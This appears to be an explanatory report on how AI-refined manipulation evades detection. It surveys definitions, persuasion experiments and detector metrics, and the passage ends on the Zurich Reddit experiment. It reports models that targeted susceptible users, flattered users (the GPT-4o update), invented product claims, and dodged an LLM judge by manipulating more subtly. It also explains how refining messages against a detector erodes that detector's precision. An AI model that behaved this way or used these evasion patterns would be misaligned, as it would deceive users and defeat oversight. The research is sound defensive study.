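# AI-refined manipulation that escapes detection, and the methods for detecting it

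## What counts as manipulation, and what it means to escape detection

AI-refined manipulation is the use of artificial intelligence to improve a misleading message, version after version, until it changes what an audience thinks or does without anyone objecting. The usual tool is a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text and writes new text on request. An LLM can write many versions of a message in minutes. A person or another program scores them, keeps the best and uses those to start the next round, a process called iterative refinement. Advertisers and campaigners have always redrafted their copy, and the process is not sinister in itself. It becomes a problem when the score rewards messages that influence people without being recognised as manipulation, because each round then removes more of the features that would give the manipulation away.

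Readers, platform moderators, fact-checkers, AI companies and academic researchers all try to detect manipulative messages, with methods that range from careful reading to statistical tests on thousands of accounts. Some look for falsehood, some for machine-written text, and some for accounts that act together, and it is easy to confuse these searches.

Suppose a woman called Ruth posts a review of a kettle. She writes that she has used it every morning for two months, that it boils a litre in under three minutes, that the handle stays cool, and that it is quieter than her old one. All of this is true, but she doesn't mention that the manufacturer gave her the kettle and paid her to write the review.

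### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, in the widest sense, is changing what someone thinks or does. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes legitimate persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and distinguishes it from manipulation, which skips that process by deceiving them. Ruth's review gives many reasons that readers can inspect. Boiling time, for example, matters to someone buying a kettle, and anyone with a stopwatch can check it.

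*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence. To manipulate someone, on this account, is to influence their decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weak points in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion (which leaves a person only one reasonable option) are both open, because people usually know when they are facing an argument or a threat.

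Deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief, is one way to hide an influence. Susser and colleagues give the example of someone who wants their partner to clean the house and makes up a visit from their mother. A manipulator can also hide an influence without saying anything false, by framing a fact to encourage one interpretation or hinting that everybody else has already chosen.

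Ruth's review fits the definition. A shopper who takes her for an ordinary customer trusts her more than the manufacturer's own brochure, and the review exploits that trust without disclosing that she was paid. Whether it also deceives depends on how strictly one defines deception. No sentence in it is false, but readers come away with a false belief about why Ruth wrote it. The philosopher Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that misleading people about one's aims is also deception in a broad sense, and that hidden influence therefore always involves some deception.

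Klenk does not think that manipulation has to be hidden, though. A father repeatedly tells his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, and she cancels the trip. She can see what he is doing, but it still seems manipulative. A teenager nagging for a new phone, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), hides nothing either. Susser and colleagues reply that such people are usually trying to conceal their tactics and failing, so they have only attempted manipulation.

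That reply creates a problem. If manipulation requires an unaware target, then a car salesman is not manipulating a buyer who sees through his flattery, even though he is doing exactly what he would do to a less alert buyer. Klenk objects that whether an act is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does. He also objects on moral grounds. If targets can end manipulation by noticing it, some of the blame shifts to those who fail to notice, and policy shifts towards educating the public when it should restrain the manipulators.

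According to Klenk, someone acts manipulatively when they use some method to try to get a person to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for it. This was first called "careless influence". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) prefers "indifference", because many manipulators plan carefully and are careless only about reasons.

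If Ruth's review carried a clear label saying "The manufacturer paid for this," all or most of the hidden influence would be gone on Susser and colleagues' account. On Klenk's account, whether the review is manipulative would still depend on how the manufacturer picked the four sentences. If it chose them because they show a buyer why the kettle is worth having, the review is honest persuasion. If it tried forty sets of true sentences and kept whichever sold the most kettles, it was indifferent to the buyer's reasons, and the review is manipulative even with the label. On this account, iterative refinement that scores only the effect would count as manipulative almost automatically. Klenk takes the same view of YouTube's "watch next" system, which picks videos to serve its goal, regardless of whether they give the viewer any reason to watch.

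This breadth is also a weakness. On Klenk's account, parents who steer a small child without explaining themselves count as manipulators, though he suspects their manipulation is often permissible. He concedes that avoiding an overly broad verdict on generative AI remains a challenge.

The accounts also differ over the AI system's role. It can be a manipulator's writing tool, or it can steer people itself in conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, use "AI manipulation" for the second case, in which the system covertly moves what people believe, feel or decide towards a goal they cannot see. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, give an example close to Ruth's, in which a cooking assistant mentions a particular brand of appliance without disclosing the sponsorship. They add that such behaviour can emerge as a side effect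 of training, without anyone planning it. A definition that requires intention excludes this unplanned bias, but Klenk's can include it because it depends only on the function the influence serves.

For detection, it makes sense to draw on both views and define manipulation as influence that works by hiding its aim or source, or by bypassing the person's judgement. Some cases will remain unclear. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, holds that no set of conditions defines manipulation and that cases range gradually from clear manipulation to innocent influence. If he is right, even well-trained people will disagree about how to label some messages, and detectors will learn from inconsistent labels.

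### Disinformation and influence operations

Disinformation is primarily a policy term. The European Union's definition, given in the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Europe and Disinformation*, covers verifiably false or misleading information that is created and spread for economic gain or to deceive the public intentionally, and that may cause public harm. It excludes reporting errors, satire and openly partisan commentary. Misinformation is false content that people pass on without meaning to mislead. The Carnegie Endowment (2020), a think tank, complained that EU institutions were using "disinformation" as a catch-all, which blurred the difference between someone who unwittingly shares a false story and a hostile state that runs a campaign.

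Ruth's review fits this scheme poorly. Someone paid for it in the hope of economic gain, and it misleads readers about its source, but its claims are true and a review of one kettle hardly causes public harm. Simion (2023), in *Knowledge and Disinformation*, would drop the requirements of falsehood and of an intention to mislead, and would define disinformation as content that has a disposition to generate ignorance. This wider definition covers more of what campaigns do, but it gives fact-checkers much less to check.

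An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. The EU's diplomatic service coined the phrase "foreign information manipulation and interference" for state-sponsored cases. EU DisinfoLab's *Countering disinformation* explains that this concept depends more on how the actors behave than on the content they publish. A single paid review is not an influence operation, but if a manufacturer directed three hundred of them under different names to sell a product, the campaign would have the same structure as a political one.

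### Who checks, and what each checker sees

A reader of a product review has the text, a name and perhaps a star rating, and judges from tone and plausibility whether the reviewer owns the product. Readers sometimes sense pressure without being able to identify it. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had chatted with a manipulative AI agent through an early version of a warning interface, and one recalled feeling that the agent was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Such partial awareness is hard to fit into any definition that classes people as either aware or unaware.

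The platform's moderators compare a post with the rules, and they can also check how old the account is, how often it posts, and whether it gave forty products five stars in one afternoon. British law has a rule that covers Ruth's case exactly. *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), defines a fake review as one that is presented as based on a genuine experience but isn't. A concealed incentivised review may be entirely genuine, but somebody commissioned it and the reader cannot tell. Both are illegal. The incentive need not be money; it can be a free product or an invitation to an event. A disclosure that appears only behind a "learn more" link does not count. According to the CMA's *Hidden ads*, platforms must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent such reviews and appropriate steps to remove them. The rule is clear but hard to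 apply, because the incentive doesn't appear on the page.

Fact-checkers test claims that evidence could settle. They can time Ruth's kettle and find that she told the truth, but a vaguer review would have given them nothing to test. Srivastav and colleagues list strategic vagueness ("some experts believe...") as one of ten categories of covert steering by language models, because it guides the reader's interpretation without making a falsifiable claim.

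Escaping detection always means escaping a particular check. Ruth's review gets past the reader, the moderator and the fact-checker, though none of them was careless. They examined the page and the account, but the deciding fact is in an email between Ruth and the manufacturer. An auditor with access to the company's books might find it in minutes.

### Four questions about one message

A message can be machine-written, false, manipulative or covertly organised, and it can have any one of these properties without the other three. A finding about one is easily mistaken for a finding about another.

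A pensioner buys a kettle with his own money and asks a chatbot to turn his notes into a review. The review is machine-written, but nothing else is wrong with it. His neighbour writes her own review and says the kettle holds two litres when it holds 1.7. Her claim is false, but it is an honest mistake by one person acting alone.

A shopkeeper puts up a handwritten sign, with his name on it, that reads "Only three left on the shelf." This is true, because he puts out three at a time and keeps sixty in the back. The sign is manipulative because it makes customers hurry for no good reason, even though a human wrote it, it contains no falsehood and no hidden organisation is behind it.

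It is harder to imagine a post whose only fault is covert organisation. Suppose the manufacturer learns that some kettles overheat and, to avoid a fuss, quietly asks its staff to post a warning from their personal accounts. The warning is accurate and written by people, and it persuades readers with a reason they can check against the serial number on their own kettle. If the posts instead persuaded readers by seeming to come from many independent people, they would be manipulative as well. Ruth's own review fails two of the questions because it is manipulative and covertly arranged, but it is neither false nor machine-written.

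OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, very likely Russian in origin, whose operators generated social media posts to promote the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community with a street address in Israel. Investigators found that 34 of the 36 research articles they sampled from the institute's website were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. A detector of machine-written text would find little in a paper that academics wrote, and a fact-checker might well confirm its contents. Investigators traced the campaign through the social media posts and the accounts behind them, whose operators wrote their prompts in Russian and tried to disguise their location.

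### The basic measures of a detector

A detector is anything that sorts items into suspicious and unsuspicious, such as a person, a statistical test or an LLM judge (a language model asked to decide whether a text has some property). Suppose a detector checks 1,000 kettle reviews, 100 of which are manipulative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 80 | 20 | 100 |
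| Innocent | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of manipulative items that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Prevalence is the share of all items that are manipulative, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are manipulative, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. More than a third of the flagged reviews are therefore from honest reviewers, even though the detector flags only 5% of innocent reviews. Precision drops further as manipulation gets rarer, and Srivastav and colleagues conclude that this trade-off dominates any audit unless the false-positive rate is extremely small.

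Most detectors give each item a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more manipulation but also accuses more innocent people. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen manipulative item higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't account for how common manipulation is, and a detector with a high AUC can still miss most manipulation at the very strict threshold that a large platform would need.

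Calculating these numbers requires knowing the right answer for every item. Srivastav and colleagues built their own test set for this. They wrote workflows that make a language model show a given kind of covert steering on cue, and ran 400 prompts in each of ten categories, with half of the prompts triggering the behaviour. This gives known answers, but at a prevalence of 50%, which an ordinary stream of messages is unlikely to match. A platform doesn't have known answers. It can investigate the 125 flagged reviews and estimate the detector's precision from them. But to find the 20 manipulative reviews the detector missed, it would have to investigate the 875 unflagged reviews by hand, which the detector was meant to make unnecessary.

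## How AI refinement changes a message

Suppose the kettle manufacturer gives an LLM its product sheet and asks for forty short reviews. The company shows each review to a few hundred shoppers, counts how many buy the kettle, keeps the three that sell the most and asks the model for forty more like them. After five rounds, it has tested two hundred reviews and can pick the most effective one without knowing why it works. Ruth posts that review under her own name.

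Here the score is the number of sales, and iterative refinement improves only the text, because the manufacturer never changes the model. A program can do the same thing inside a live conversation by generating a dozen possible replies and sending the one with the highest score. A developer with access to the model can also train it, adjusting its internal parameters so that it is more likely to produce high-scoring text from the first draft.

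Choosing the version with the highest score improves a message even if the score predicts real effect only moderately well. If the scores of the candidate versions follow a bell curve, the best of forty is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in real effect is roughly that figure multiplied by the correlation between the score and the real effect. With a correlation of 0.5, the winning review is about 1.1 standard deviations better than average at selling kettles. The rest of its high score comes from other features that raise it, such as length or a warm tone, and repeated rounds add more of these as well.

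### What the score leaves out

A manipulator usually wants a vote, a purchase or a lasting belief. These are slow or expensive to observe, so the score measures a substitute. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, lists several that researchers use, including human annotators and LLMs that play the audience. Companies with large platforms can also count their users' actions.

Human raters read a message and judge how convincing it is, or which of two messages they would act on. They read attentively because they are paid to, and they can report only what they think would influence them. A shopper scrolling past Ruth's review may respond to things that no rater would mention.

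A simulated audience is much cheaper than a real one. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4's forecasts of 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real results, but it also cites warnings that simulated people can misrepresent human behaviour. Refinement makes such errors matter more, because it favours wording that the simulated audience rates more highly than real people would.

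Live engagement data records real behaviour, but often not the behaviour that matters to the sender. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to rewrite advertisements, with past click-through rates (the share of views that lead to a click) as the score. In a ten-week test in 2024 with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those who had this model achieved a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those whose model imitated curated examples. The researchers acknowledge that clicks are only a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady score. An advertisement that promises too much can attract clicks without leading to sales.

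Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn heart-emoji "Love" reactions. The most strongly trained version got 28% more of them in a live test, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and a model trained too strongly to earn hearts began to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

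Belief shift, the change in a person's stated belief compared with a control group, measures real influence more closely than any of these. It is also more expensive because it requires surveying people before and after they see the message. It still only records what people say they believe, often a few minutes later.

### Training a model to change political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion by how much people's beliefs shifted. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing political issues with one of 19 language models.

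The researchers trained chatbots to persuade in two ways. First, they had models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Second, they trained a separate scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict belief shift. Using this model's scores, the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

They also compared eight sets of instructions. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Some techniques with a good reputation in psychology, such as reframing an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the conversation to personal data added less than one point.

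An LLM with web search then checked 466,769 of the models' claims, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings. It rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but this percentage tended to drop where persuasion rose. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on belief shift | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted belief shift (open-weight Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
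| Imitating persuasive conversations (same models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The score used to select replies did not measure accuracy, so selection did nothing to preserve it. But the last row suggests that false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate, it made more false claims and was no more convincing. They cautiously conclude that inaccuracy is a by-product of making as many claims as possible. They estimate that a system combining the most persuasive choices of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. In those conditions, the AI made 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate, compared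 with 16%.

Refinement helped weak models most. Choosing among replies raised the smallest Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is much larger and more expensive. The same method added only about 0.6 points on average to models that leading companies had already trained heavily. The gain for small models affects who can produce refined manipulation, because a small open-weight model can run without any company monitoring its use.

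### Sales, votes and likes

El and Zou ran a similar exercise with simulated audiences. They gave two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, about a thousand product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles, and had the models write two messages about each. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who each picked the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the simulated people's comments on both messages.

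Each trained model was compared with its untrained version on new material, and GPT-4o was used to look for misrepresentation and disinformation. These are the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
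| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

The rise occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In an advertisement for a watch case, a model added a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, a model changed the death toll from 78 to 80.

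El and Zou present this as a tradeoff between competitive success and honesty. Their summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and the full results are more mixed. Qwen's sales barely rose, yet it misrepresented products more often. Llama did better on social media while its disinformation fell. Most of the other results fit the tradeoff, but the absolute rates are low. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, and about 95% of its posts still contained none.

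The team checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated figure. Nobody ran the same check for elections or social media.

A made-up claim that a product contains silicone is fairly easy to detect, since anyone with the product sheet can check it. A score that counts only sales or votes leaves such errors in place because they don't lower it.

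### How much of the gain is information

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, then compared AI with expert human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reused the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in the earlier comparison. Participants discussed ten British policy questions in text chats, without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

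The AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. After 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 points. In a separate test with real money, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per £1 bonus compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

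The advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers slowed the AI down. It normally replied with almost 300 words in under a second. When it was limited to the debaters' pace of about 55 words every 92 seconds, it did exactly as well as they did, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

A sceptic could find these results fairly reassuring. The AI seems to win by supplying more facts per minute, which is not a sinister technique, and deliberate lying did not make it more persuasive in the earlier study. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political chats, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. Outside a paid survey, few people may sit through a 14-minute argument about policy with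 a stranger. AI also does not win every comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools seven studies with 17,422 participants and finds that the results vary widely, largely with the setting.

Whether adding claims to a message bypasses people's judgement depends on why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. In both cases, people would be responding to reasons. But they might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims, which would bypass their judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

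The evidence on accuracy makes the innocent reading harder to fully accept. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants could in principle inspect and reject the reasons they were given, but at 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, they mostly failed to.

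Refinement can disguise a message's purpose even if there is a limit to how far the message can sway people. The sceptic is probably right that refinement has not uncovered an irresistible psychological trick. Still, if Ruth's refined review sells only slightly more kettles than her first draft but no longer reads like an advertisement, the manufacturer has gained a good deal.

### Manipulation of a susceptible few

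Averages can also hide what happens to particular people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, where the model acted as a therapist, most simulated users rewarded sound advice. A minority, whom the researchers had described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to do what they already wanted, such as take drugs.

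Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from context and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Nobody programmed this strategy, which is the best one for earning approval from both groups.

A tester who reads 50 random conversations from such a system has a 36% chance of seeing none with susceptible users. A standard benchmark may miss the behaviour entirely, because its questions contain none of the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues found that the model that had learned to target the susceptible 2% scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). No real people took part in these experiments, but the pattern persisted when the researchers stopped telling the model outright that certain users were gullible.

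Within months, a related weakness appeared in a real product, OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update for which the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training score. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and users in a small trial had liked it, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The company began to withdraw the update three days after release. It believes several changes combined to cause the problem, so the ratings may be only part of the explanation.

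*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar effects in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In a sample of 1.5 million, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have already adopted a false belief. This evidence is observational, and people who rate conversations may not be typical. The paper also tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Picking replies by its score changed the problem little, so a broader score seems less dangerous than user approval alone.

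Neither OpenAI nor Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model treated susceptible users differently from everyone else. The evidence that models do this still comes from simulation.

### When the detector becomes part of the score

Williams and colleagues tried to fix their models by having an LLM judge read each conversation and remove the harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but it led a booking assistant whose booking tool kept failing to manipulate customers more subtly. Without the judge, the assistant had learned to tell customers that their flight was booked. With the judge, it stopped lying and learned to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is much harder to catch than a false booking, which the customer discovers sooner or later.

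The judge had flagged lies, but lying was only one way to avoid a bad rating. Every detector relies on some feature that usually accompanies manipulation, such as a false claim or an urgent tone. This link holds when writers ignore the detector. Once the detector's result counts toward a message's score, selection favours messages that lack the feature but still manipulate the reader.

The detector in the previous section flagged 80 of 100 manipulative kettle reviews and 45 of 900 innocent ones, for a precision of 64%. Suppose that every manipulative reviewer can test ten versions of a review against it and posts one that passes, if any does. If each version has an independent 20% chance of passing, all ten fail only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). The detector then flags about 11 manipulative reviews, but it still flags 45 innocent ones because honest reviewers write once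 and don't check. The same detector's precision therefore drops to about 20%. In practice, versions of the same review resemble one another, so their chances of passing would not be independent, and precision would still drop but by less.

Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, found that fake news revised in response to a detector's feedback was considerably harder to detect than earlier machine-written fake news. Some real campaigns have asked models to hide signs of automation, but refinement can make messages harder to detect even when the manipulator doesn't intend it. If a platform deletes the reviews it flags, those reviews can't generate sales, so scoring reviews by sales favors the ones that escape detection.

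The argument applies to fixed detectors whose verdicts the writer can observe. Defenders can keep retraining a detector or keep it private, though deleting a post still reveals the verdict. *RADAR* (2026) presents a fake-news detector trained alongside a generator that keeps adapting to it, with early evidence that the detector also performs better against a generator it was not trained with. Defenders can also use evidence that rewording cannot change, such as the manufacturer's payment to Ruth.

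## What readers notice, and whether warnings help them

Readers are the first to check a message. They may notice that a machine wrote it, or that it serves an aim the sender hasn't admitted. These are different skills, and a person can have either without the other. A shopper who is good at recognizing chatbot prose might suspect the pensioner who had a chatbot tidy up his notes, but would have no reason to suspect Ruth if she had retyped the manufacturer's points in her own words.

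### Recognising machine-written text

Most people do little better than guess when asked whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of news text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 such judgments, and their scores for human and machine writing differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. Text from models small enough to run on a good home computer was as hard to identify as text from GPT-4o.

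Talking to the writer doesn't seem to help people recognize AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked by text chat in teams of three and then said which teammates they thought were AI. They chose "AI" in 217 of 685 judgments about AI teammates, a detection rate of 32%, and in 245 of 887 judgments about human teammates, a false-positive rate of 28%.

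Experience of marking or teaching does little to help readers recognise machine-written text. In a test included in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. Training hardly helps either. In earlier work cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), training raised accuracy only to about 55%, even though the texts came from GPT-3, a much older model.

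Some people can reliably recognize machine-written text, though. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read newspaper and magazine articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by leading models of 2024, and to explain each verdict. Four readers who did not use chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. A fifth reader, who edited chatbot text every day, got almost everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar habits. On the first 60 articles, these five regular users caught an average of 93% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Over all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once.

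The regular users had learned which words and sentence patterns chatbots overuse. One had noticed the names that chatbots often give people, and about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude did contain an Emily or a Sarah. The other readers mistook unusual words and a neutral tone for signs of a machine, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than chatbots, when they make more.

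Five people is a very small sample, and the researchers picked four of them because they resembled someone who had already done well. One of the five caught only 59% of the machine-written articles overall, and none of the final 30, which a model had written to sound more human. The majority vote was still accurate because the others relied on different clues, but those clues quickly become outdated as models change. The readers were also paid to study a whole article, while a shopper looks at Ruth's four sentences for only a few seconds.

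Machine writing may be even harder to recognise when the message is true. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised it in 58.6% of fake news items but in only 44.6% of truthful ones, which is worse than chance. Perhaps people who spot something false are quicker to suspect that a machine wrote it.

### Recognising a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to work through hypothetical decisions with an AI agent. The decisions were either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that probably didn't exist and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to the agent for at least ten turns,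 then rated the options again.

One agent tried to help, another secretly steered people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same secret aim and a list of established psychological tactics. With emotional problems, about 42% of the people who interacted with either steering agent switched to a harmful option, compared with 13% of those who interacted with the helpful one. With purchases, the figures were about 60% and 28%, although the paper's abstract gives 36% instead of 28%.

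The psychological tactics made no detectable difference to these decisions, but they made the steering easier to notice. When people commented on their purchases, 29% of those whose agent used tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose agent had only a secret aim. When they commented on emotional problems, fewer than 10% of either group did. Between 76% and 87% of people found the steering agents helpful.

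These comments probably understate people's suspicions, because the researchers didn't ask about motives. Participants also had no money at stake, and because the products had no brand names, they had little to go on besides the agent's advice. The comparison between the two steering agents is more informative than the absolute numbers, and suggests that people noticed the steering mostly because of the obvious tactics.

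In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios to see which kinds of behaviour they noticed. Participants readily objected to faked authority, commercial bias and intrusive questions. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, because chatbots normally behave that way. A few recognised the manipulation but preferred it because it was comforting or convenient.

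In a larger study, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people sought advice from GPT-4o on an ordinary question such as "Should I start investing?" Before and after the conversation, they rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100, for instance that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky. Some of the GPT-4o agents had a harmful hidden aim, some a benign one and some none.

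Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, because it includes people whose agent had no hidden aim and counts rises and falls alike. A harmful aim doubled the odds of someone moving towards the harmful belief, which is a better measure of the manipulation.

### Whether manipulative cues predict the effect

Software might catch a hidden aim that readers miss by looking for the tactics that usually go with one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the use of such tactics matches the effect on people. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

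In the explicit condition, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and told it to use manipulative cues. In the non-explicit condition, they gave it the covert goal but told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. A control group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to an AI. Participants stated their view before and after, then had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

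An LLM judge checked the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attacks on outsiders. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies in the explicit condition and 8.8% in the non-explicit condition. Yet there was no detectable difference between the two conditions in how much they changed people's views or actions on policy. On most measures, both did better than the cards.

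Results on the other topics were more mixed, though nobody counted cues there. With explicit instructions, the AI strengthened more people's existing views about investments and reversed more people's preferences about supplements. But when the goal was to strengthen preferences about supplements, the non-explicit AI did worse than the cards. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure.

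In the policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less change in belief, while attacks on outsiders and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings correlated with more. The researchers didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested. The model may also have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the guilt didn't cause the failure to persuade.

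A count of cues is therefore decent evidence that someone tried to manipulate, but poor evidence that they succeeded. The attempt still matters, because trying to frighten a person into a decision is objectionable even if it fails. But a detector that ranked the policy conversations by number of cues would put the explicit ones far ahead, although both kinds influenced people about equally.

It would also miss a lot. If 8.8% of replies contain a cue and each reply is independent, a conversation with five replies has a 63% chance of containing none. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would leave even more without any. Even a detector that recognised every cue would find nothing in most of these conversations. If fear and guilt do put people off, a manipulator who refines messages by keeping whatever works best will drop them for that reason alone, which makes detection harder.

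Shen and colleagues reached a similar result when they applied four existing detection methods to their advice conversations. The correlations between eight of the nine resulting scores and the amount of belief change were within 0.05 of zero. The exception was a rating of the agent's overall persuasiveness, which had a correlation of only 0.14. The weak correlations may be partly due to how they measured belief change, because counting movement in either direction adds a good deal of noise.

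### An experiment on people who didn't know

Unlike these participants, users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView did not know they were in a study. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary users. For some comments, a language model first guessed personal details about the poster, such as age and politics, from their earlier posts.

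According to the team's draft paper, the AI's comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments, and no user raised a concern that an AI had written them.

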